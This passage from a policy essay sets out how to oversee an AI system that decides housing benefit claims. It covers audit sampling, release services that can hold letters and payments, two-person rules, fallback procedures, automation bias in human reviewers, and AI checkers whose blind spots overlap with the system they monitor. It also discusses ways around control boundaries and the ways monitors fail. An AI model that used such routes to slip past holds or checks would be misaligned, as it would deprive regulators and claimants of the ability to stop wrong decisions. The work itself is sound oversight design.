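How the overseer draws the sample matters. Hall found that some California counties chose precincts with random-number software from the voting system's own vendor, which allows the vendor, at least in principle, to influence which of its results officials check. Alameda County drew numbered ping-pong balls from a tumbler, which anyone could watch, although flaws in the procedure made some precincts more likely to be chosen than others. Hall also insists that counting must finish before the draw, because otherwise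 the numbers can change during the audit. For a benefits agency, this means lodging the day's hash before announcing the sample.

Humboldt County also shows the value of sampling single cases instead of groups. The 197 missing ballots were about 0.3 percent of the county's 64,293, but they all came from one precinct, so a tally of two precincts would probably miss them. A random draw of 1,000 individual paper ballots, about as many as two average precincts contain, would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Officials would then have needed to match each ballot to a machine record, which is difficult when ballots are secret. Benefit claims have case numbers, so the example agency could easily match each claim to its record. At 20 minutes per claim for a proper review and a phone call, 1,000 claims would take one reviewer about 51 working days.

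The body overseeing the example agency should probably combine the methods. It could hold the hashes for every decision, which cost almost nothing and contain no readable personal data, and an encrypted copy of the files for adverse decisions only. It could then spend most of its staff time on samples from source data. Requests would still be useful for emails, contracts and other material that no automatic log contains.

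### When only the operator can use the record

AI agents already produce plenty of records, but most of these records are designed for developers. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public sources on AI agent systems: 46 research papers and 17 others, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each, they recorded whether a reader could clearly see certain functions.

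| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| Way for a person to contest an action | 1 | 28 |

The only clear example of contestability came from general work on designing AI that people can challenge, and did not describe a working agent. The high counts in the last column reflect the many artifacts that mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when the review happened or which effects the operator could undo.

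These counts don't show how common such controls are in practice. Shi and DiFranzo chose artifacts that described their systems in detail. One person did the main coding, and the paper reports no results from a second coder. A company may have good recovery procedures without publishing them, and researchers writing about how agents use tools have little reason to discuss appeals. Still, the same pattern appeared in the research papers and the other sources, and it fits the purpose of most traces, which is to help engineers find bugs.

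Keeping more data wouldn't be enough. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose workers and users to surveillance without making it easier for them to get a mistake corrected. They recommend giving each audience a limited view of the same record, with a common identifier linking the views. An engineer might see every database query, while the shop worker would see the wage the system used, the documents it counted and left out, and the office responsible.

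For her, the identifier could be a reference number printed on the refusal letter. Without one, she could not point a tribunal to the record of her case, even if the agency had kept it perfectly and every hash matched.

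## Placing the power to stop decisions outside the system

An inspector with a complete record can discover that the software misread the shop worker's wage, but the worker's refusal letter will still go out unless somebody can stop it. People who see a reason to stop a system often lack the power to stop it. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes lawmakers pressing the US aviation regulator to pause a tool already in use around Washington. Individual members of Congress can question an agency and urge a pause, but they can't order one.

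### Four levels of intervention

An overseer can hold one case, hold a class of cases, suspend the whole system or end its authorization. A suspension is temporary and does not revoke the agency's permission to use the system. Larger stops delay more correct decisions, so they need better evidence or a short time limit.

| Intervention | Who should hold the power | Evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
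| Hold one case | Any reviewer or inspector | A specific doubt, such as a payslip that doesn't match the database entry | Minutes, before the letter or payment leaves |
| Hold a class of cases | The agency's internal unit or the regulator | A few errors that seem to share a cause | Within an hour |
| Suspend the system | The same two bodies, with two people agreeing | Errors of unknown extent, or records that no longer match | Within a day, with the fallback procedure ready |
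| End its authorization | The regulator, subject to a court | A full investigation, or a known fault the agency hasn't fixed | Weeks or months |

A class hold works only if someone outside the AI system can tell which cases belong to the class. Suppose the system wrongly refuses people who are paid weekly. If only the system records how often each claimant is paid, the regulator can't identify those cases without relying on it and has to hold all housing benefit refusals. The separate upload service could ask claimants how often they are paid, so that the regulator could hold only the refusals of people paid weekly.

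EU law already provides for the last level. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the authorities enforcing the AI Act can require a provider to withdraw or recall a system. In some circumstances, the authorities can also ask other companies to restrict access to the interface customers use to reach it. An agency that uses the system could therefore lose it at short notice, even if it had no other way to pay people.

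### Separating the recommendation from the release

In the central design, the AI system recommends a decision and a separate *release service*, which the overseeing body can command, puts it into effect. Only the release service holds the keys to the bank's payment channel, the letter printer and the register of penalties. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for AI agents, applies the same rule. An agent may propose an action, but the action takes effect only after a separate boundary authorizes it.

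*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a security company, proposes a more detailed version in which a permission covers one exact action, works once, and can expire or be revoked. Two sets of rules govern the permission. The lower set can add requirements to the upper set but can't weaken them, so a regulator could write the upper set and the agency could write the lower one.

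With this design, the shop worker's refusal would go through six steps:

1. The AI system recommends a refusal because it has read her monthly wage as 1,900 and the limit is 1,800.
2. The release service fixes the recommendation in that form. If the system later changes the amount or the letter, the service treats it as a new recommendation.
3. The service checks the evidence that the rules require, such as the caseworker's approval and the upload service's list of documents. Evidence that is missing, out of date or contradictory doesn't count.
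4. It checks whether a hold covers the case.
5. If everything passes, it issues a permission to print this letter to this claimant, valid for one day.
6. Just before printing, the mail service presents the permission. The release service checks again for holds and marks the permission as used.

If the system had counted two payslips and the upload service had counted three, step 3 would stop the letter. But if the system had counted all three and misread the wage, the refusal would pass. Wu and colleagues state that their checks don't establish that the evidence is true. People can stop a wrong refusal at the release service, but only if someone notices that it is wrong.

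Now suppose the regulator learns at ten in the morning that the software is misreading weekly payslips, and orders a hold on housing benefit refusals. The order goes straight to the release service, which cancels the unused permissions for those refusals and stops issuing new ones. The order also tells the AI system to stop recommending them. The AI system keeps recommending refusals all day, perhaps because the message is stuck in a queue, but the recommendations pile up in the release service and no letters go out. The hold can't stop letters printed before ten, so the agency has to reverse those decisions.

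A hold might arrive at the same moment as the printer's request. Wu and colleagues tested 100 such collisions in a small prototype for bank transfers, and each ended in a valid final state. In another 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts were made to use one permission, and exactly one succeeded each time. The results show that the logic works on one machine, but Wu and colleagues do not claim that the prototype is ready for real use.

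*Faramesh* calls its boundary "non-bypassable by construction", while Wu and colleagues treat non-bypassability as something to establish for each installation. The second view is safer for an agency, because a caseworker may still be able to email a refusal from an old template, or the vendor may have kept a key to the printer from the testing phase. The agency has to find and close these routes around the boundary before it can rely on a hold.

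### What happens when nobody answers

Sometimes the release service will get no answer, because a reviewer is ill, the AI system is down or the regulator's office is closed. Wu and colleagues would have the service refuse any action that lacks valid evidence. Refusal is a sensible default for a company's bank transfers, where a late payment is usually better than a theft, but for someone who relies on housing benefit, a missed payment may be the worst outcome.

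The default should therefore depend on the decision. Adverse decisions should wait, and existing payments should continue at the last confirmed amount. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) adopts a similar rule for humanitarian aid. Software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". But a family at the bottom of the queue still gets nothing if the money runs out first.

Staffing is also a difficulty. Suppose 40,000 of the example agency's daily decisions renew existing payments, 10,000 concern new claims or changes, and half of those 10,000 are adverse. If all 5,000 adverse decisions had to wait for a proper review, the 40 reviewers would clear 1,560 and the queue would grow by 3,440 a day. The agency would need 129 reviewers to keep up. Until it has them, it could apply the waiting rule only to cases where a required check has failed or a hold applies. It should also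 limit the wait, for example by making a provisional payment to new claimants after ten working days.

Continuing payments by default will produce some overpayments. The law should bar the agency in advance from recovering those caused by its own failure to answer. Otherwise, claimants will have to repay that money after the outage.

An agency may also want to stop payments itself, usually to prevent fraud. *CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over next 6 months, official says* (Robles, 2026) reports on such a plan, part of a technology-enabled drive against fraud and waste at the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. A suspension is an adverse decision for the person or firm expecting the money, so the release service should require the same evidence as for a refusal, even if the agency calls the suspension a precaution.

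### One person or two

The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which software recognizes people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, the organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Because this check comes before any action, it can prevent a wrongly identified person from being stopped.

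The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so this exception could cover much of its use. The two people also needn't be independent of the system or each other. They may work for the same organization, and one may be the person operating the system, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

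At a benefits agency, one person should be able to put adverse decisions on hold, because a mistaken hold mostly causes delay. If the rule required two people and the second was asleep, a fault discovered at midnight would continue until morning. Stopping payments or suspending the whole system should require two people. Lifting a hold should also require two, including one from the body that ordered it. Otherwise a manager with a growing backlog could end a regulator's hold alone.

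### Authorizations and holds that expire

If an authorization lapses after a year, or whenever the vendor replaces the model, the agency has to show that the system still works. With no end date, the regulator has to prove that a running system is harmful. The release service can enforce this by refusing recommendations from a system whose authorization has lapsed.

This only works if the regulator can realistically refuse to renew the authorization. An agency that depends completely on the system can submit poor evidence a week before the authorization lapses and point out that millions of people need to be paid, and the regulator will probably renew. Making the evidence due three months before the lapse would help, but the agency would still need another way to pay people.

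Holds should expire too, or a forgotten one could leave claimants waiting indefinitely. A single official's hold might last 24 hours unless a second person confirms it, and a confirmed hold might last ten days unless the regulator renews it. When the hold ends, the release service shouldn't send all the waiting refusals at once. The evidence behind them may be out of date, since some claimants will have lost a job or moved during the hold. The agency should check each case again under the corrected rules before asking for a new permission.

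### Why the fallback procedure decides whether anyone will use the power

A *fallback procedure* is a way to keep serving people while the AI system is switched off. Without one, an order to suspend a benefits system would stop payments to people who have done nothing wrong, and few officials would sign it. American federal agencies must already have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly. For a benefits agency, such a plan is of limited use unless it also covers how claimants will be paid.

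Recent cyber attacks in Britain give some idea of how well fallbacks work. They didn't test AI oversight, but they forced public bodies to manage without software they normally rely on. On November 26, 2026, an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which took several online services down. DWP (2026) announced the next morning that regular benefit and pension payments would continue as normal. It makes about 2.5 million of these payments a day, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). Meanwhile, 8.4 million people on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, couldn't reach their online accounts.

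New claims were harder. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* told people to try to claim each day and write down when they tried, because DWP could backdate most claims. It couldn't backdate three disability benefits, so people had to claim those by phone. DWP also promised not to penalize anyone who missed an obligation because of the attack. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), an entry in an incident tracker, adds that 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines and that some claimants reported late or missing payments. Universal Credit accounts were back by December 3, but Peters's *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (2026) reported that access might still be intermittent.

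Kensington and Chelsea, a London council, was in a worse position after a cyber attack in November 2025 and couldn't process any housing benefit, according to Octavia's *Cyber attack on several London councils* (2025). The Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people who can't afford them, managed better. UK Parliament's *Response to Legal Aid Agency cyber attack* (2026) records that payments to providers continued under contingency measures while the agency's services were offline. A regulator could order a suspension at an agency like DWP and expect most existing claimants to still be paid, but the same order at an agency in the council's position could leave tenants without money for rent.

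If the example agency's system is switched off, the agency can still issue the 40,000 daily renewals from a list of existing payments, but staff must make the other 10,000 decisions. If a full decision by hand took 20 minutes, one person could make 19.5 a day, and the agency would need 513 staff. A provisional award, based on what the claimant declares on a one-page form, might take six minutes. The agency would then need 154 people: the 40 reviewers and 114 others who know the form and can leave their usual work. An agency that has cut its staff to pay for the software may not have 114 people to spare.

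The staff would also need:

- paper and phone versions of the form, with the current benefit rates and income limits
- a copy of the payment list, with each person's bank details, last amount and next due date, stored outside the AI system
- an agreement with the bank to accept payment files from the fallback team
- a simple register of provisional awards, so that the agency can check them later

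The agency should keep several weeks of payment lists, because if the AI system wrongly cut thousands of awards on a Tuesday, Wednesday's list would repeat the error.

Caseworkers should be able to send manual decisions through the same release service, so that holds still apply while the AI system is off. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) recommend something similar for armed forces that depend on commercial models. They want every model to deliver its output in a common format to a state-owned layer, which makes it easier to replace one model with another. They also warn that a system that stops when its model is unavailable may be safer than one that carries on regardless, but is brittle if nothing can replace the model. Their argument is conceptual and concerns a very different setting, but the warning applies equally to rent payments.

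### When emergency stops and rollbacks fail

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stops will work for AI agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent works in new situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but after an irreversible action there may be no such state. They call Article 14's requirement for a stop button naive because it assumes that people can follow an agent's behavior in real time and that halting it is feasible.

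The first point is strongest against automatic switches, because a regulator can order a hold for a reason nobody listed in advance, although somebody has to notice the problem first. A benefits system is easier to contain than an agent with free access to the internet. However strange its reasoning, it can affect claimants only through a few channels, mainly payments, letters and penalties, and the release service controls all of them. The first point gets stronger as agencies give their agents email accounts and access to other departments' systems.

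The second point applies fully to benefits, because restoring last week's database won't get the shop worker's flat back. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a safety design for AI agents that saves a copy of a file or database before an agent changes it, but acknowledges that this can't undo a sent email or an action on someone else's system. It concludes that the design must rely more on limits applied before execution, and that a person should approve irreversible actions on outside systems.

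At the example agency, the simplest such limit is a delay. If every refusal waited one working day in the release service before printing, a hold could always stop about 5,000 of them. An inspector who found a fault within that day could stop the affected letters instead of repairing the damage later. Automatic limits, such as a hold that begins when refusals rise well above their usual number, can also help. But neither measure would catch a fault that causes a few wrong refusals a day and goes unnoticed for a month.

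### The harm of a wrongful stop

Stopping a system can also hurt people. Suppose a fault affects 2 percent of the example agency's adverse decisions. A ten-day hold would keep 1,000 wrong decisions from taking effect and delay 49,000 correct ones. If a fault instead inflated 2 percent of the 45,000 daily payments, a ten-day hold on all payments would prevent 9,000 overpayments and delay 441,000 correct ones.

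Both holds delay 49 correct decisions for each faulty one they catch, but delaying payments can do much more harm. Most people whose refusal arrives late lose some time, whereas people whose housing benefit arrives late may fall behind on the rent, and a back payment two weeks later may not satisfy the landlord. A regulator can therefore hold refusals on fairly weak evidence, but should hold payments only for a narrow class of cases and with a provisional payment in place.

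Claimants who need a refusal in order to appeal could ask for it during a hold, and the agency could send it with a note that the decision may be wrong.

Officials may also avoid using the power because a mistaken hold is visible and can be traced to them, while the harm from a missed fault is spread across people they never meet. Protecting staff who order a hold in good faith would reduce this bias. A short initial hold also helps, since a mistake then delays decisions by only a day.

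### Sidney's test and authority drift

A regulator with the legal power to stop a system, and even a release service to command, can still lose the ability to stop it over time. Arthur Sidney's Institutional Authority Test, which Solum (2026) presents in *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?*, addresses this problem. Sidney argues that meaningful human control is a property of institutions. A responsible person or body must receive the relevant information, have authority over the particular function, have the practical and technical means to intervene, and keep all three as systems and vendors change. The test has six parts. The questions in the table apply them to a hold on refusals at the example agency and aren't Sidney's wording.

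| Part of the test | Question for the example agency |
|---|---|
| Authority | Which law lets the regulator hold refusals? |
| Intervention authority | Can its duty officer order a hold without the agency's consent? |
| Accountability | Who answers for a hold that was mistaken or came too late? |
| Runtime governance | Who watches the refusals while the system is running? |
| Coordination | Do the agency, regulator, bank and mail service know their parts in a hold? |
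| Public legitimacy | Can claimants find out that a hold is in force, and why? |

Sidney lets several bodies share the authority, provided someone can trace a path from the evidence to a decision and then to a binding action. Robodebt had no such path, because the tribunal's rulings didn't oblige the department to change its method.

*Authority drift* is Sidney's term for the gradual transfer of practical decision power to AI systems or outside providers without anyone explicitly deciding to give it up. At the example agency, it might begin when the vendor offers to maintain the release service along with the case system. A year later, a busy manager lets the vendor lift short holds once its engineers report a fix. Then the last caseworker who knows the paper forms retires. Each step is convenient and doesn't look like giving up control, but by the end the regulator can't stop refusals without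 the vendor's help.

Expiry dates counter drift because someone has to decide explicitly, each time, whether the system should continue. For that decision to mean much, the agency should have to demonstrate a hold and a day of fallback payments before each renewal, without the vendor's staff present.

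## Reviewing decisions when there are too many to read

A hold on refusals begins when somebody notices an error, but the example agency's reviewers can properly read only about 3 percent of its decisions. How many errors they notice depends on how they read each case and which cases reach them.

### How often people miss a wrong answer

An experiment with school marks closely resembles a caseworker's check of a refusal. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 serving teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark. The work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other, so the mark was either too harsh or too generous. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an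 AI system had.

When the mark under review was too harsh, the teachers' own marks ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark if the harsh one was labelled as a colleague's, and about 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI system's. The raw difference is about 14 percent, or 22 percent in the paper's regression. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. This is bad for claimants, because a wrong refusal is a harsh error. But the AI label accounts for only a small part of the problem. Even when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and the teachers had the correct answers in front of them, they removed only about half of a three-point error.

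People also catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of those from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission, but only 31 percent of those that broke the task's written rules about what to count. At the example agency, a reviewer who opened the payslip would probably spot a misread digit, but might miss a one-off bonus that the benefit rules say to ignore.

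Experiments with online workers may exaggerate automation bias, because the workers have little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies that gave experts a task from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Training may also reduce the bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public.

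A field trial with American child protection workers gives the best reason for optimism. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let the workers consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly selected group of reported families before deciding whether to investigate. The workers didn't follow the score mechanically. Children in that group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigations stayed the same.

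These workers had advantages that many caseworkers lack. They met in teams of about five, discussed each case, and had information the algorithm didn't have, including details of the current allegation. The tool gave them a score rather than a draft decision. A caseworker working alone from the system's summary and a proposed refusal is in a much weaker position. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving reviewers their own sources of facts than for human review in general.

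### Mistaken assumptions about reviewers

Rules on oversight often assume favorable conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, examines these assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

A decision can be automated in practice even if a person officially makes it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. As with any override rate, that figure alone can't show whether the officers deferred too much. But if they accepted the ratings because a computer had produced them, the decisions were in practice automated.

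Human review also depends on reviewers being free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

Adding explanations may not solve the problem, because an explanation can make an error more convincing, particularly if the same system produces both. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

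Reviewers' goals also matter. In an experiment by the European Commission's research center, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received advice from either a fair or a discriminatory system. They were no more likely to follow the fair system's advice, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A better screen won't do much for claimants if reviewers believe their managers want refusals.

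### Changing how reviewers work

In many public bodies, an official sees the system's assessment and clicks one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials who use RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. Yet only about 18 percent of the people it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials don't see this figure when they use the tool.

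Agudo and colleagues tested whether people's accuracy depends on seeing an AI system's assessment before or after making their own. In their first experiment, 150 members of the public judged the likely guilt of defendants in three criminal cases after reading witness statements. A fictitious AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants saw its assessment before giving their own, and half saw it after. Across this and a second experiment, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

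Evidence from a different setting supports this. *First Impressions* (2026) examined how AI summaries of user reviews affect people's opinions. The summaries influenced people most when they came first and when they were negative. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their minds.

Having reviewers judge first is therefore the best-supported remedy, although these participants were not officials. An earlier experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe also found that it reduced automation bias without eliminating it. At the example agency, the reviewer would see the lease and payslips, enter the rent, the wage and a decision, and only then see what the system had decided. The queue would also have to mix approvals with refusals, because a reviewer who receives only refusals knows the system's answer before opening the file.

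A second remedy is to make rejecting the system's answer as easy as accepting it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. The extra work led people to correct fewer figures and miss more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias.

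Overall accuracy didn't fall, however. It was 68 percent with the extra work and 66 percent without it, because people doing the extra work also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. The change in the kind of mistake people made is still bad for a benefits agency, because an overlooked wrong refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, while a needless second look takes the agency ten minutes. The agency could ask reviewers to enter the wage from the payslip whether they accept or reject the decision, but Beck and colleagues didn't test that version. They did test a bonus for the most accurate participants, which made no meaningful difference.

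Caseload limits have the weakest experimental support of the three. The EDPS recommends allowing enough time for each review but supports this mostly with examples. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. However, the simple correlation was close to zero, and slower people may be more careful. The agency can still set a sensible limit by measuring how long it takes to open and compare the documents.

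### Choosing cases at random

If every decision has the same chance of selection, the cases that reviewers read also provide evidence about the cases they don't. The overseeing body can use simple probability to decide how many cases they need to read.

If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error. The chance that all 150 are correct is 0.98^150, or about 0.048.

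Reviewers can miss errors in the cases they sample. If 2 percent of decisions contain an error and reviewers notice only half the errors they see, each case has a 1 percent chance of revealing one. The chance of finding at least one error in 150 cases then falls from 95 percent to 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78 percent. The agency would need to review about 300 cases to get back to 95 percent. More careful reading can therefore partly substitute for a larger sample, and vice versa.

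Estimating the error rate takes more cases than finding one error. For a margin of one percentage point either way, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the calculation is:

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 753

So the agency needs about 750 cases, which it could collect by reviewing 150 a day for five days. But if reviewers miss half the errors, the estimate will settle around 1 percent, half the true rate, and a larger sample will only make that wrong figure look more precise. To correct the estimate, the agency has to know what share of errors its reviewers miss, which it can measure by planting known errors among the cases.

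A daily sample can also show when to consider a hold. At a 2 percent error rate, a sample of 150 cases contains three errors on average, and eight or more on only about one day in 90. If the rate doubled to 4 percent, the sample would contain eight or more on about one day in four. An alarm set at eight errors would therefore rarely be false and would usually detect a doubling within about a week, provided that reviewers notice the errors.

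The EDPS points out that reviewers usually read sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody sees. The one-day delay in the release service partly solves the first problem, since reviewers can read the sampled refusals before the letters go out. The second problem is unavoidable with sampling, which helps people outside the sample only if finding an error leads to a search for similar cases.

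### Sampling by category and by risk

Random samples often miss errors that cluster in a small group. Suppose all the day's errors fall in one category of 500 decisions, such as claims from people with two part-time jobs. The category makes up 1 percent of the day's 50,000 decisions, so a random sample of 150 would include none of it 22 percent of the time, and would then miss the problem even if all 500 decisions were wrong. If only one in ten were wrong, the sample would miss the problem 86 percent of the time.

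*Stratified* sampling avoids this by dividing the decisions into categories and drawing a random sample from each. If one in ten decisions in a category is wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including an error. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 26 percent, but daily samples of 30 would almost certainly include an error over 20 working days.

To get an overall error rate, the agency has to weight each group's result by the group's size. If 40 percent of decisions are wrong in the category of 500 and 1 percent are wrong in the other 49,500, the true rate is about 1.4 percent. Reviewers who took 150 cases from each group and pooled them without weighting would find errors in about 20 percent of cases.

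The categories should follow plausible causes of error, such as the type of document, how often someone is paid, the language of the application and the software version. Most categories should divide up the adverse decisions, because a purely random sample of 150 would include only about 15 of them. Where possible, the labels should come from outside the AI system, because if the software mistakes a weekly payslip for a monthly one, it will probably also put the claim in the wrong category.

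*Risk-based* selection sends reviewers to the cases where errors seem most likely. Many American states already use it for food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated how states might choose cases to check before payment. In one method, a statistical model trained on records from 2022 and 2023 ranked the 2024 cases using factors such as income, household size and shelter costs.

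Those records come from a random sample of households receiving SNAP, which states select every month. Auditors re-examine each household's file, interview the household again and collect new information. Without such a sample, a risk model could learn only from errors that earlier reviewers happened to find. It would keep sending reviewers to the same kinds of case, and the errors they found there would seem to confirm its predictions.

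Even this sample includes only households that receive benefits, so a model trained on it learns about wrong payments but not about eligible people who got nothing. To find wrongful refusals, a benefits agency has to sample refused applications. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulations don't establish whether the tools would reduce such refusals.

### Why the system's confidence can't be the only trigger

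Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output. An agency could send the decisions with the lowest scores to a person and let the rest go through, which is sometimes efficient. Suppose the 1,560 decisions with the lowest scores have an error rate of 10 percent. Reviewers who read them all would see 156 errors, compared with about 31 in a random selection of the same size.

At an overall error rate of 2 percent, the system makes 1,000 errors a day. Of these, 844 would be among the 48,440 decisions it was more confident about, which nobody would read. The agency would see a high rate of corrections in the decisions its reviewers did read, and might conclude that they were catching most of the errors.

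A confidence score can also be uninformative. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this kind of routing with GPT-5-mini on nearly 1,600 questions that required skills such as reading long documents, checking facts and detecting deception. Using people's answers where the model was less confident raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, which limited how much even perfect routing could have helped. GPT-5-mini is small by current standards, and newer models may judge their own reliability better.

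Better models won't remove the problem for the shop worker. If the software reads her wage as 1,900 and the limit is 1,800, it can calculate with near certainty that she earns too much, even if the payslip was attached to the wrong claim. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases, because it may not detect that they are unusual or may have no mechanism for referring them. The agency or vendor also sets the confidence threshold, and could lower it when the review queue gets too long.

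Low confidence is still a useful reason to review a case. The EDPS recommends more sampling where confidence is low, which works if the agency also samples high-confidence decisions.

### Germany's rule for automated tax assessment

German law combines several ways of choosing cases. Rules that took effect on January 1, 2017 allow fully automated tax procedures, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. The tax authorities can use a risk management system to pick out cases for an official to check. Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code sets four minimum requirements for such a system:

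1. It must ensure that officials comprehensively review a sufficient number of randomly selected cases.
2. Officials must review the cases that the system picks out.
3. Officials must be able to choose cases for comprehensive review themselves.
4. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives.

The first requirement can reveal errors that the risk rules don't anticipate. The third lets an official follow up a tip or a pattern that no rule describes, such as several odd returns from clients of the same adviser. Together they prevent the system from having sole control over which cases a person sees.

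The law doesn't define how many cases are "sufficient", and it requires the authorities to take cost-effectiveness into account. A short-staffed tax office could argue for a very small sample. A benefits law could avoid this by requiring a sample large enough to meet a set standard, such as a 95 percent chance of detecting a 2 percent error rate.

The Fiscal Code also forbids publishing details of the risk system if this could jeopardize consistent and lawful taxation. Some secrecy makes sense, because people could otherwise learn which false deductions escape a check, but this doesn't justify keeping the rules from an outside auditor. The court that examined the Dutch SyRI scheme had to rule without seeing its risk model. A German court hearing a taxpayer's case, or an auditor, could face a similar difficulty if the rules were withheld from them too.

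The purpose of the system affects which errors it finds. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes the aim as detecting risky cases to prevent tax evasion, which directs attention to people who may have paid too little. German tax authorities must also consider facts in the taxpayer's favor, as a Bundestag (2026) research paper explains. A benefits agency's risk rules should flag people who wrongly received nothing as well as people who received too much.

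### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could read the 48,440 decisions a day that the example agency's people can't. Most of those decisions would realistically get no review otherwise, so even a mediocre AI reviewer could help. If it caught 45 percent of the system's 1,000 daily errors, it would flag 450, far more than 40 people could find by reading a random 3 percent of decisions.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation suggests how much review time could be saved. In one version, an AI tool read each SNAP file and flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the pay stub. Of the 27 jurisdictions that began with error rates of 6 percent or more, 25 fell below 6 percent with a risk model alone, 19 with AI flags alone, and 26 with both. In the 25 that fell below 6 percent both with the risk model alone and with the combination, the risk model alone typically took about seven times as much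 review time.

These results show how much a good tool would be worth, but not that one exists. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in a file, that 80 percent of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would need five minutes to check a flag but ten for each part of a file they searched without a flag. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that AI can't flag something that leaves no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. A missing payslip at the example agency might also leave no trace.

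A checker also misses more errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the system. Suppose a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's misses 10 percent of the system's errors, or 100 out of 1,000. If it instead shared the weaknesses that caused half of those errors, it would miss all 500 of them plus 10 percent of the other 500, for a total of 550. Its miss rate would rise from 10 to 55 percent, and a test on errors from some other system might not reveal this.

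Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, but did not measure how often this happens. Models may also favor their own output over other work, so an agency that used one model both to decide claims and to judge caseworkers' corrections would risk a review biased toward the original decisions.

To make the checker more independent, the overseeing body can run it, use a model from a different developer, and give it the original documents from the upload service instead of the case system's entries. It can also withhold the system's answer from the checker. The checker would read the shop worker's payslips and report a wage of 1,400, and a few lines of ordinary code would compare this with the 1,900 in the database. Different developers may still train their models on much of the same material, so the agency should measure how much the models'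 errors overlap. Human reviewers would find about 60 errors in 20 days of random samples if they missed none. The share of those that the checker had also flagged would estimate its catch rate to within about 13 percentage points.

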